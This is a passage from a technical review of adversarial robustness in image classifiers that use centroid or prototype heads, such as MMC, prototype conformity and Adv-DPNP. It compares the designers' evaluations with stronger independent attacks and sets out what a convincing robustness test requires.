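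In the designers' own results, a black-box attack beat a white-box one, which is one of the warning signs that Athalye and colleagues listed. SPSA with only 128 estimates reduced the MMC network's accuracy to 15.8%, compared with 23.4% under untargeted PGD with 10 steps and 21.9% with 50 steps. The same happened with the other four losses, including softmax, where accuracy was 1.9% under SPSA and 8.0% under PGD. The problem was therefore at least partly in the untargeted PGD attack and was not specific to MMC. Targeted PGD with 50 steps was stronger and reduced the MMC network's accuracy to 15.1%.

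Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-110 to see whether larger networks help. On CIFAR-10, MMC's accuracy under 50-step untargeted PGD was 31.4% with the ResNet-110 and 24.8% with the ResNet-32. Softmax's accuracy under attack stayed near 3%, and they concluded that MMC makes better use of depth.

The CIFAR-100 results hardly support this. The deeper MMC network, a ResNet-110, was more accurate than the ResNet-32 under the targeted attack (23.7% compared with 15.1%) but less accurate under the untargeted one (16.5% compared with 21.9%). Each network's lower accuracy across the two attacks was therefore similar, at 15.1% for the ResNet-32 and 16.5% for the ResNet-110.

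### Prototype conformity and transferred attacks

Mustafa and colleagues tested their prototype conformity loss on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They used a six-layer network for the first two and a ResNet-110 for the others. They attacked these networks with FGSM, two iterative versions of it (one with momentum), C&W and PGD, all of which rely on gradients.

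They report a robust accuracy of 46.7% on CIFAR-10 and 36.1% on CIFAR-100 under PGD with a perturbation budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. They do not state alongside these figures whether they trained the networks on attacked images, so the robustness cannot clearly be attributed to the loss alone.

Mygdalis and Pitas (2023) made a separate comparison that does not depend on adversarial training. In *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness*, they trained a ResNet-101 with several such losses. In their own designs, each class has a learned center and radius. The loss penalizes images of the class that fall outside the resulting sphere and images of other classes that fall inside it. A newer version adds two terms that compare the features of pairs of images from the same class.

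They trained every network on softmax for 200 epochs and then fine-tuned it for 400 with the loss under test. They avoided white-box attacks altogether, arguing that examples crafted on another network cannot be stopped by masked gradients. PGD examples from a softmax ResNet-101, with ε set to 0.1, left these CIFAR-10 accuracies:

- 57.6% for center loss
- 61.6% for prototype conformity
- 60.7% for the original sphere loss
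- 65.1% for the newer version

Transferred examples are a weak attack, though, because they succeed only where the two networks make the same mistakes. A second softmax network, trained from a different random start, would also resist some of them. The comparison doesn't include such a network as a target, so we can't tell how much of the 61.6% comes from the prototype conformity loss.

Mygdalis and Pitas then tested the fine-tuned networks on adversarial examples made from one another. The prototype conformity network still classified 73.5% of images correctly when the examples came from the center loss network and 79.5% when they came from the original sphere network. Examples from the plain softmax network lowered accuracy the most for all four targets. One explanation is that the new losses lead networks to use different features. Another is that PGD produces weaker examples on the fine-tuned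 networks, as it would if their gradients were masked. A white-box attack with a loss based on the centroids could help decide between the two.

### Five-step attacks on the simplex loss

In 2020, Ali and colleagues tested their Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss with five-step PGD and two targeted attacks. One targeted attack takes five gradient steps toward the next class in the list. The other, JSMA, takes up to 200 steps, each changing the pixel that most favors the target class. In their plotted results, networks trained with their loss stayed more accurate than those trained with cross-entropy or with three methods that smooth a network's response to its input.

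Ali, Migliorati and colleagues (2023), in *Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss for accurate, adversarially robust deep classifier training*, added FGSM, DeepFool and SPSA to these tests. They report that a network trained with their loss still reached about 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under five-step PGD at budgets of 0.04 and above, where the other methods fell to random guessing. This figure must refer to their larger network, a Shake-Shake-96 with 96.2% clean accuracy, because their ResNet-18 reached only 83.0% on clean images.

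They measure the attack budget relative to the largest pixel value in the image, so a budget of 0.04 is about 10/255 for most images. If correct, the result would be far better than anything Pang and colleagues found for MMC, but there are several reasons to doubt it.

Ali and colleagues report no PGD attack longer than five steps, which is very few. Pang and colleagues saw accuracies drop sharply between 10 and 50 steps. The perturbation budgets are also uncertain. For CIFAR images, the 2020 paper gives a maximum of 0.006, or about 1.5/255, while the 2023 paper gives 0.06. The rest of the PGD setup matches, so one of the two values is probably a typo.

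It is also unclear what the attack maximized. Ali and colleagues describe an attacker who raises "the loss over the whole batch", using batches of 100 images. If they mean the training loss, the attack does not work as written, because the formula for that loss needs at least 110 images for ten classes.

The formula could be changed to avoid this, for example by using only the variance of each coordinate, but it would still be a poor objective because an attacker could raise the loss by moving a class's features closer together without causing any errors.

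Cross-entropy on the outputs would be little better. The class means lie 70 units along their axes, so the correct output for a typical image is about 70 higher than the others, and the gradient almost vanishes.

The DeepFool results also suggest a weak attack. The usual DeepFool score is the average ratio of the change's length to the image's length, so erasing every image would score 1. On CIFAR-10 with the ResNet-18, the scores were 2.53 for the simplex loss and 1.43 for ordinary cross-entropy. If the scores have their usual meaning, DeepFool's changes were on average larger than the images, even against the cross-entropy network, which had no defense.

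The most informative result comes from SPSA, a gradient-free attack. At a budget of 0.02, with 50 steps and 8,192 estimates per step, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.0% with the simplex loss and 20.5% with cross-entropy. Doubling the number of steps changed each figure by about a tenth of a point. The simplex loss did much better than cross-entropy, but its 57.0% is far below the 85% reported for PGD at twice the budget. Different networks could explain part of that difference, since the SPSA results do not name the architecture. Even so, SPSA reduced accuracy by at least 26 points from the clean level, whichever of the two networks was used, while PGD reduced the Shake-Shake network's accuracy by about 11. The gradient-free attack again seems to have been more effective than the gradient-based one.

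### Deep repulsive prototypes

Serban and colleagues knew that stronger attacks had defeated MMC when they presented their deep repulsive prototypes, but they argued that wider separation could still replace adversarial training. Their method pushes the centroids apart for 100 epochs, freezes them, and then trains a ResNet-18 to bring each image's output close to its class centroid.

The loss for training the network, as printed, is

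(1 − D(z, μ_y))²

where D is described as the distance between the output z and the centroid. Read literally, this is smallest when the output lies exactly one unit away from the centroid. The formula fits the stated aim only if D is a measure of similarity that equals 1 for a perfect match, such as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

The attack was PGD with a budget of 8/255:

| Dataset and training | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps |
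|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, softmax | 93.7 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, repulsive prototypes | 92.0 | 51.3 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-100, softmax | 73.8 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100, repulsive prototypes | 71.7 | 20.5 | 20.0 |

When Serban and colleagues doubled the perturbation budget to 16/255, the CIFAR-10 network kept more than 60% of its robust accuracy. They called the results competitive with adversarial training, for which they cited accuracies of 46% to 57% under 20-step attacks on CIFAR-10. They took most of those figures from other papers, and several come from larger networks.

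Robust accuracy depended heavily on choices that barely affected clean accuracy. After 100 epochs, a network with 100 outputs reached 48.7% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 91.0% on clean images, while one with 200 outputs reached 38.7% and 91.1%. There is no obvious geometric reason for this difference, because ten equidistant centroids need only nine dimensions.

Robust accuracy also fell when training went on too long, while clean accuracy stayed stable, so Serban and colleagues used small learning rates and stopped early. They suggest that large updates push features toward the boundaries. It is equally possible that these settings changed how well PGD worked.

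To check for gradient masking, Serban and colleagues attacked their network with adversarial examples generated on a softmax ResNet-18. Their network classified 72.5% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, and an adversarially trained network classified 75.1% correctly. Their network's accuracy was higher than under the white-box attack, which they took as a sign that its gradients were sound. This check catches only severe masking, because PGD can lower accuracy more than a weak transferred attack does even when its gradients are poor. They ran no gradient-free attack and do not state whether PGD maximized the prototype loss or another loss.

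Serban and colleagues also compared the network's errors under attack with those of an adversarially trained network. More than 65% of the misclassified images were the same, compared with the 40% to 50% expected if the errors were unrelated. Some images are evidently easier to attack whatever the training method, and several of these had surface details that resembled those of pictures from the wrong class.

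### Differences in protocol

The experiments used different networks and budgets, so their headline figures do not rank the heads. They do show how differently the designers tested their work:

| Experiments | Longest PGD attack | What PGD optimized | Gradient-free attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, MMC | 200 steps | Distance to a centroid | SPSA, up to 8,192 estimates |
| Ali and colleagues, 2020 | 5 steps | Not specified | None |
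| Ali and colleagues, 2023 | 5 steps | A loss over batches of 100 images | SPSA, up to 8,192 estimates |
| Serban and colleagues | 100 steps | Not specified | None |
| Mygdalis and Pitas | Transferred examples only | Loss of another network | None |

The highest white-box robust accuracy, about 85%, was measured with the shortest attack. Repulsive prototypes had 48% accuracy after 100 steps on an unspecified loss, and MMC had 25% after 50 steps on the distance to the centroid. Pang and colleagues reported the lowest of the three figures, for MMC, largely because they tried hardest to break their own network, but even they never ran PGD on the objective that their appendix recommends for causing errors.

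## Independent re-evaluations with stronger attacks

In 2020, two independent groups attacked networks trained with the Max-Mahalanobis center (MMC) loss, and both reduced the networks' robust accuracy to nearly zero. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues designed a separate attack by hand for each of the thirteen defenses in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks, on every network in their study, including one trained with the prototype conformity loss.

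Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defenses that illustrated different ideas, each accepted at a major machine-learning conference. MMC represented the defenses that replace softmax cross-entropy with another training loss. They expected it to be a strong candidate because it improved on an earlier defense, Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis. They beat all thirteen and offered their code or adversarial examples to the designers before submitting the paper. One team did not reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

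### The attack on MMC

Pang and colleagues had claimed 24.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues first examined the network's logits and found the largest near 0 and the rest near −200. These values arise because each logit is the negative squared distance to a class centroid, and the centroids are 14.9 units apart. With gaps this large, the cross-entropy gradient vanishes.

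The evaluators first divided the logits by a large constant, a technique that had already broken defensive distillation, an older defense. Accuracy under attack fell from 24% to 18%. Dividing every logit by the same constant doesn't change the predicted class, so they took the drop as a sign that the loss function had been hindering the earlier attacks.

They then removed the softmax from the attack and minimized

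‖z − μ_t‖²

for each wrong class t in turn. In such a multi-targeted attack, an image counts as misclassified if any of the nine attempts succeeds. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031, which is fractionally smaller than 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues don't name the optimizer or the number of steps behind this result, but their overview lists MMC among the defenses that show the value of trying different optimization methods. They write that MMC fails for a reason similar to that of k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. In that defense, a tiny change to the image alters which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another, and the gradient on one plateau gives no information about the next. They report no result for MMC combined with adversarial training.

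### Why the original attack fell short

In the MMC paper, Pang and colleagues describe attacks on the distances to the centroids. This contradicts Tramèr and colleagues' statement that the paper did not analyze adaptive attacks and that its PGD maximized cross-entropy. When Croce and Hein ran 100-step PGD with cross-entropy on an MMC ResNet-110, the network still classified about 86% of the images correctly. Pang and colleagues reported 31.4% accuracy under attack for that architecture, which they could hardly have reached with cross-entropy.

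The earlier targeted attack used the same objective as the one that later broke the defense, apart from a factor of ½, but it left 26.6% of images correctly classified. It appears to have tried only one wrong class per image, while the later attack tried all nine. This matters because an image that is hard to move to "truck" may still be easy to move to "cat".

The untargeted attack could use its perturbation budget to push features outward without changing the predicted class. The gradient of its objective with respect to the features is z − μ_y, the vector that MMC training shrinks toward zero. PGD takes full-sized steps even when the gradient is small, but their direction depends on the error that remains after training. For example, with the three centroids at (2, 0), (−1, 1.73) and (−1, −1.73), an image of class 1 might have features at (2.1, 0.1). The gradient is then (0.1, 0.1), and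 moving the features in that direction increases the lead of class 1 over both other classes.

The margin objective, which Pang and colleagues used only in the C&W attack, avoids this problem. For the nearest wrong class k, it is

‖z − μ_y‖² − ‖z − μ_k‖²

The terms in ‖z‖² cancel, so the gradient is 2(μ_k − μ_y) regardless of where the features lie or how compact they are. In the example it is (−6, 3.46), which points from the correct centroid to the nearest wrong one.

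Croce and Hein ran PGD on the margin between logits, which is a difference in squared distances to the class centers if the logits are the negatives of those distances. With the step size that Pang and colleagues used, 2/255, this attack reduced the accuracy of the MMC ResNet-110 to 0.5%, compared with the 31.4% originally reported. Croce and Hein also used 100 steps instead of 50, but Pang and colleagues had found that more steps hardly helped with their own objective. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the difference in objectives.

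This result makes the comparison with k-winners-take-all less convincing. An attack using ordinary gradients and steps defeated the ResNet-110 once it had the right objective, so the gradients must have been useful beyond a tiny region. The ResNet-32 could behave differently, but no published result suggests that it does.

In the original data, the average ℓ2 change in the untargeted C&W attack was only 0.17, which suggested that PGD was missing adversarial examples, and later attacks confirmed this. The C&W average was not conclusive by itself because an ℓ2 length does not determine the largest change to a single pixel value. A change of length 0.17 could alter one value by 43/255, far over the budget of 8/255, but it fits within the budget if it is spread evenly over just 30 values.

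### AutoAttack on centroid heads

Two features of AutoAttack matter for distance-based heads. The first is that its version of PGD adapts the step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset iterations. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if progress has stalled, it halves the step size and continues from the best image found so far.

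The other is a loss that ignores the scale of the logits. For a target class t, Croce and Hein maximize

−(h_y − h_t) / [h_(1) − ½(h_(3) + h_(4))]

where h_(1), h_(3) and h_(4) are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. Suppose the squared distances from an image's features to the four nearest centroids are 10, 150, 210 and 210, with the correct class nearest and the target next. The loss is −140/200, or −0.7. Multiplying all features and centroids by ten multiplies every squared distance by 100, but the loss is still −0.7. The cross-entropy gradient is already zero in single-precision arithmetic at a lead of 140.

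AutoAttack uses this loss to target the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images still classified correctly under each component of the attack at 8/255, with an ordinary adversarially trained network for comparison.

| Network | Clean | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, scale-free loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
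| MMC, ResNet-110 | 93.5 | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Prototype conformity, ResNet-110 | 89.2 | 8.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 33.9 | 0.3 | 32.3 |
| MMC with adversarial training, ResNet-32 | 80.9 | 57.1 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 49.7 | 43.5 | 55.0 |
| Adversarial training alone (Mądry and colleagues), WideResNet-34-10 | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |

The cross-entropy attack lowered the plain MMC network's accuracy by only four points, while two other attacks reduced it to zero. Among the study's 49 networks without random components, this was the one whose robustness the cross-entropy attack overestimated most. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also lowered accuracy far more than the cross-entropy attack did, which Athalye and colleagues had listed as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients.

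Square Attack alone would have seemed to support the robustness claim, because it left the MMC network with 35.8% accuracy, more than Pang and colleagues had claimed. A gradient-free attack with limited queries can reveal masked gradients, but its failure is poor evidence that a network is robust.

AutoAttack had a smaller effect on MMC with adversarial training, lowering its accuracy by 11.5 points, from 55.0% to 43.5%, so this network retained real resistance. Square Attack was again stronger than the cross-entropy attack, by more than seven points, whereas on the ordinary adversarially trained network it was eight points weaker. The MMC head apparently continued to weaken cross-entropy attacks after adversarial training, which makes cross-entropy results for such networks unreliable.

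### Prototype conformity and the step size

AutoAttack reduced the prototype conformity network's accuracy to 0.3%. Croce and Hein compare this with a reported 32.3%, but the headline figure from Mustafa and colleagues was 46.7% at a perturbation budget of 0.03. The 32.3% therefore seems to come from a different experiment, and the comparison does not directly test the 46.7% figure.

The network failed for a different reason from MMC. Croce and Hein also ran ordinary PGD with three fixed step sizes, using 100 steps and five random starts each time. The percentages of images still classified correctly were:

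| Objective and step size | MMC | Prototype conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, ε/10 | 85.7 | 17.0 |
| Cross-entropy, ε/4 | 85.7 | 13.8 |
| Cross-entropy, 2ε | 85.7 | 4.4 |
| Margin between logits, ε/10 | 1.9 | 18.3 |
| Margin between logits, ε/4 | 0.5 | 14.8 |
| Margin between logits, 2ε | 1.4 | 4.4 |

Changing the attack's objective accounted for nearly all of the drop in MMC's accuracy. It had little effect on prototype conformity, but increasing the step size from ε/10 to 2ε reduced that defense's accuracy by about three quarters.

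A step of 2ε is normally too large because it moves each pixel value to one end of its allowed range, so the attack jumps between extreme images instead of refining one. It worked worse than smaller steps on most networks in the study. Croce and Hein suggest that where it works best, the defense has made the loss unsuitable for gradient methods, and PGD with huge steps acts as a partly guided random search. The description of k-winners-take-all as having gradients that hold only very locally therefore fits the prototype conformity network better than it fits MMC.

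Even the best PGD run left 4.4% of the images correctly classified, while the boundary-seeking attack FAB left 0.7%. Four of the five attacks that Mustafa and colleagues had used were FGSM or iterative versions of it, including PGD; the fifth was C&W. Tramèr and colleagues point out a similar pattern in another defense's evaluation, and note that if one such attack fails, similar attacks are likely to fail too.

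### A defense based on code words

Tramèr and colleagues note that MMC resembles another of the thirteen defenses they evaluated, which Verma and Swami proposed in 2019. That defense assigns each class a code word, a string of zeros and ones, and trains one or more networks to predict the digits. The outputs form a vector, and the classifier picks the class with the nearest code word. This is in effect a centroid head with fixed centroids at the corners of a cube, although Verma and Swami also hoped that using diverse networks would improve robustness.

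Verma and Swami reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. The second figure cannot reflect real robustness. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform gray, and no classifier can then exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes.

The cause was numerical. The code applied a sigmoid to each output, then a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm to compute the loss. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm and attacked with a margin loss, which reduced accuracy to below 20%. They then reduced it to below 5% by targeting each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts and counting a success at any step, even if later steps undid it.

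### When a defense weakens adversarial training

Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of a new defense with adversarial training are less robust than adversarial training alone. Designers often suggest these combinations because they assume the two kinds of protection add up.

The clearest example is k-winners-take-all, whose designers claimed that under attack on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 13.1% accuracy and an adversarially trained one 50.0%. Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of 40, but the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then smoothed the loss by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell to 0% for the ordinary network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained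 one. For comparison, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 without the defense kept 43.2% accuracy in Croce and Hein's tests, though with a different training recipe.

Adversarial training works only if PGD finds adversarial examples to train on. If the defense stops PGD from finding them, the network trains on altered images that mostly don't fool it and never learns to resist the ones that would. The same weak attack then fails again at test time, so the defense combined with adversarial training looks robust.

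MMC with adversarial training did not collapse in this way. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 43.5%, close to the 43.2% of that ResNet-18 and the 44.0% of Mądry and colleagues' larger network. Croce and Hein did not test an adversarially trained softmax network with the same ResNet-32 architecture, so we can't tell from their results whether MMC helped, hurt or made no difference.

### What the re-evaluations leave open

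Neither of the two studies tested the Gaussian mixture loss, the Gaussian class-conditional simplex loss or deep repulsive prototypes, so neither shows that these defenses are broken.

Pang and colleagues, who designed a rival method, trained a network with the 2018 version of the Gaussian mixture loss and measured 4.9% accuracy under 50-step PGD. This is an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy, and an attack adapted to the loss, which theirs was not, could lower it. The figures for the other two heads come only from their designers and have not been independently confirmed.

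Tramèr and colleagues say they do not wish to claim that the underlying ideas "hold no merit whatsoever", and that some versions may well improve robustness. They object to the evidence, since a designer who claims robustness has to support the claim with a strong adaptive attack.

MMC may still have a small benefit even if its accuracy is near zero at 8/255. Ordinary softmax networks also fall to about zero at that budget, so the test cannot distinguish a head that adds nothing from one that doubles the change an attacker needs. The C&W distances, 0.17 for MMC and 0.07 for softmax, are weak evidence of such a benefit, because they are only upper bounds on the smallest successful change and the attack may have worked less efficiently on MMC. Margin attacks on both networks at 1/255 or 2/255 would give a clearer answer.

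### What a convincing test must include

The attack has to target the rule that the classifier actually uses at test time. For every head in this report, a suitable objective is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. It becomes positive exactly when the prediction is wrong, so a successful optimizer is also a successful attacker. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss "consistent" if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and the distance from the correct centroid fails this requirement. The scores to compare are:

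| Head | Score of class k |
|---|---|
| MMC and Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis, equally common classes | −‖z − μ_k‖² |
| Convolutional prototype learning | Minus the squared distance to the nearest prototype of class k |
| Gaussian mixture (2018), equally common classes | −q_k − ½ log\|Λ_k\| |
| Gaussian class-conditional simplex | The k-th output |
| Prototype conformity, as tested | The softmax logit h_k |

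The evaluator should also run targeted attacks toward each wrong class, or toward the nine or so highest-scoring wrong classes when there are many, and start from several random points. An image should count as robust only if every attack fails on it.

Running an attack for more steps does not make up for a poor objective or step size. Pang and colleagues' results leveled off between 50 and 200 steps because the attack had reached the limit of what its objective could achieve, but they took the plateau as a sign of reliability. Croce and Hein found that PGD with a fixed step size typically levels off after a few iterations, even when a better attack would make further progress. A test should therefore try a wide range of step sizes, including very large ones, or use a method that adjusts the step size automatically.

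The test should include gradient-free attacks to check whether the gradients are reliable. These attacks should use many queries and optimize the same margin. Transferred examples are a poor substitute. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claimed robust accuracy below about 50%. By that estimate, the 58% to 65% accuracy that Mygdalis and Pitas measured under transferred attacks is about what one might expect from undefended networks.

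AutoAttack is a sensible minimum because it requires no tuning. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes RobustBench, a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended networks that reports accuracy under AutoAttack alongside the lowest accuracy found by any known attack. The two can differ because other attacks sometimes find more errors. For example, a k-winners-take-all DenseNet kept 18.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, but Square Attack with twice as many queries and ten random starts reduced this to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a first test, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that no automated attack can replace one designed for the specific defense.

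The results should cover a range of perturbation sizes, from ones small enough that an undefended network still classifies some images correctly to ones large enough to bring accuracy to zero. If accuracy stays well above chance when the attacker can turn every image solid gray, the attack is failing.

Finally, the evaluation needs to compare the new head with a softmax network that has the same encoder and training schedule, using equally strong attacks on both. If the designer claims that the head improves adversarial training, both networks need adversarial training, and the attack that generates the training images must work as well against the new head as against softmax.

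## Experiments combining the heads with adversarial training

Adversarial training makes the encoder's features less sensitive to perturbations, so the head no longer has to provide most of the robustness. A centroid head is then worth using only if it outperforms a softmax head on an encoder with equally strong adversarial training.

### MMC and the choice of baseline

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-32 networks on CIFAR-10 images attacked with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, once with targeted attacks and once with untargeted ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, and every attack column uses 50 steps of PGD.

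| Training attack and loss | Clean | Untargeted, 8/255 | Targeted, 8/255 | Untargeted, 16/255 | Targeted, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, softmax | 83.7 | 47.8 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 31.2 |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0 | 53.5 | 67.0 | 45.1 | 44.7 |
| Untargeted, softmax | 80.9 | 53.9 | 69.4 | 21.5 | 38.5 |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8 | 55.0 | 70.1 | 27.7 | 39.9 |

Under the untargeted attack at 8/255, MMC's robust accuracy is 5.7 points higher than softmax's when both networks are trained on targeted attacks, but only 1.1 points higher when both are trained on untargeted ones. An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach, so the softmax network trained on targeted attacks was tested against a stronger attack than it was trained on. Training it on untargeted attacks instead raised its robust accuracy by 6.1 points, more than MMC's 5.7-point lead.

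The same thing happens at 16/255, where MMC's lead shrinks from 29 points to 6. The 29-point lead looks doubtful anyway, because doubling the perturbation budget lowered the softmax network's accuracy by 32 points and the MMC network's by only 8, and the targeted attack did slightly better against MMC than the untargeted one. The untargeted attack on MMC maximized the distance from the correct centroid, and attacks with that objective had already missed many adversarial examples on networks without adversarial training.

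Results under the C&W attack are similar. With targeted training, untargeted attacks needed an average ℓ2 change of 0.85 to succeed against MMC and 0.63 against softmax, a gain of 35%. With untargeted training, the figures were 0.73 and 0.68, a gain of 7%. The SPSA results don't help in choosing between MMC and softmax, because all four networks kept 67% to 70% accuracy, at least 13 points more than under PGD.

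AutoAttack later lowered MMC's accuracy from 55.0% to 43.5%. The matching softmax network would have to lose more than 10 points from its 53.9% to fall below MMC. Mądry and colleagues' softmax network, which has a different architecture, lost only three, so MMC may well have been less robust than the matching softmax network.

### Separating prototypes for fine-grained recognition

In *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features*, Nakka and Salzmann (2020) studied classes that look alike, such as 200 species of birds (the CUB dataset) and 196 models of cars. In attacked pictures of the black-footed albatross, they found that networks confused the bird with a related albatross because of the beak, or relied on background such as water.

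Their encoder outputs a 7×7 grid of feature vectors, one for each region of the image. Two branches then classify the image. One weights the regions with learned attention maps. The other compares each region with ten prototypes per class and turns the squared distance s into a similarity

log[(s + 1)/(s + 0.00001)]

which it multiplies by the attention for that region. The highest similarity to each prototype goes into a linear layer. Training combines the cross-entropy of both branches with a penalty on the squared distance from high-attention regions to the nearest prototype of the correct class, minus a smaller multiple of the squared distance to the nearest wrong one. Background regions end up near a separate prototype with little influence on the prediction.

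For adversarial training, Nakka and Salzmann used a fast method that attacks each training image with a single FGSM step from a random start. They compared each branch with an existing network of the same kind. The attention branch has the same architecture at test time as its rival, attentional pooling, so that comparison isolates the effect of training with separated prototypes. ProtoPNet, the rival of the prototype branch, has no attention. These are the accuracies on CUB under ten-step PGD at 8/255, all after fast adversarial training:

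| Encoder | Attentional pooling | Attention branch | ProtoPNet | Prototype branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 16.9 | 28.0 | 10.3 | 28.6 |
| VGG-19 | Did not converge | 29.2 | 9.6 | 28.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 19.4 | 23.1 | 18.4 | 19.9 |

The gains with VGG-16 are large, and better clean accuracy explains only part of them. Attentional pooling still classified correctly 31% of the images it had got right before the attack, compared with 44% for the attention branch. The gains with ResNet-34 are much smaller, at 3.7 and 1.5 points. On cars, the attention branch had no clear advantage over attentional pooling. Under a ten-step attack with momentum, the attention branch scored 55.8% with VGG-16 and 56.5% with ResNet-34, while attentional pooling scored 55.1% and 56.8%.

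The attacks were also short and maximized cross-entropy. This is a concern because the slope of the similarity formula is almost zero far from a prototype. A small reduction in squared distance raises the similarity about 5,000 times as much at s = 1 as at s = 100. The gradient therefore does little to guide an attack toward a wrong prototype until the attack is already close to it.

One result for networks without adversarial training suggests that this did weaken the attacks. On cars with VGG-16, the prototype branch kept 32.9% accuracy under direct PGD but only 23.4% on adversarial examples made on another VGG-16, although a transferred attack should not beat a direct one. After adversarial training, transferred examples were much weaker than PGD, so the same sign did not appear. However, Nakka and Salzmann did not run a margin attack, and their tests do not distinguish the effects of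 attention, clustering and separation.

### Adversarial Deep Positive-Negative Prototypes

*A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning* (Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2025) tests a method more similar to the heads in this report, using stronger baselines and AutoAttack. The method, Adv-DPNP, learns one vector μ_k per class and uses it as both the class centroid and the weight vector of a softmax head. At the start of each epoch, the algorithm rescales every μ_k to length 40. The logit is μ_k·z/40, so in practice the head picks the nearest centroid.

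For a clean image x and its attacked version x′, the loss is

½[D(x) + D(x′) + λ₁·KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′))] − λ₂·S

where D is cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared distance to the correct centroid. The Kullback–Leibler term is the consistency penalty from TRADES. S rewards separation. For each class, it takes the coordinate differences between the class's centroid and the nearest other centroid and adds up the square roots of their absolute values, then averages over classes. The square root gives the strongest push to coordinates that are close together.

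Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues wanted the centroids to reflect only clean images. They therefore block the gradient of D(x′) from reaching the centroids, so attacked images train the encoder to map them to positions set by clean images. However, the centroid update in the printed algorithm still includes the Kullback–Leibler term, so attacked images also influence the centroids.

A ResNet-18 was trained with each method for 110 epochs on ten-step PGD examples with a budget of 8/255. The attacks below use the same budget. MART is a variant of adversarial training that gives extra weight to misclassified images. Hypersphere embedding normalizes features and weights so that only the angles between them affect the output.

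| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | 83.78 | 48.20 | 57.91 | 24.98 |
| Hypersphere embedding | 80.28 | 47.29 | 57.11 | 25.73 |
| TRADES | 81.38 | 49.00 | 57.99 | 25.06 |
| MART | 79.60 | 48.18 | 53.64 | 25.61 |
| Adv-DPNP | 84.63 | 49.18 | 59.77 | 25.39 |

On CIFAR-10, the lead over TRADES in robust accuracy is 0.18 points, or 18 of the 10,000 test images, and another random seed could easily reverse it. On CIFAR-100, two other methods have slightly higher robust accuracy. Clean accuracy improves more, by 3.3 points over TRADES on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100. This matters because methods that raise robustness often lower clean accuracy.

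There is little sign that masked gradients explain Adv-DPNP's robust accuracy. Raising PGD from 20 to 500 steps lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 0.9 points, and attacking the full training loss instead of cross-entropy made almost no difference. Accuracy was 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack than under 20-step PGD, similar to the gaps for ordinary adversarial training (4.6) and TRADES (4.2).

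Adv-DPNP changed the geometry far more than the robustness. On CIFAR-10, the angle between a class's weight vector and the nearest other class's averaged 74 degrees under ordinary adversarial training and 95 degrees with Adv-DPNP, close to the 96 degrees of a ten-class simplex. For attacked images, the ratio of within-class to between-class feature spread fell by about half, from 0.161 to 0.084. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose by one point.

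Compactness also does not predict which of the other methods is more robust. TRADES had a ratio of 0.254 on the same measure, worse than that of ordinary adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues report no ablation, so the cause of the gain in clean accuracy is unknown. It could come from the centroids, from the rule that keeps attacked images from having much influence on them, or from training on clean and attacked images together with a consistency term. Testing a network with the same consistency term and an ordinary softmax head would narrow down the possible causes.

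### Wang's sensitivity argument

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a preprint from June, claims that part of a network's vulnerability comes from the linear head itself, and that a head based on ℓ2 distance is less sensitive to changes in the features. The argument compares relative changes. If an attack moves the features z by δ, the linear score z·w changes by the fraction

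‖δ‖·|cos γ| / (‖z‖·|cos θ|)

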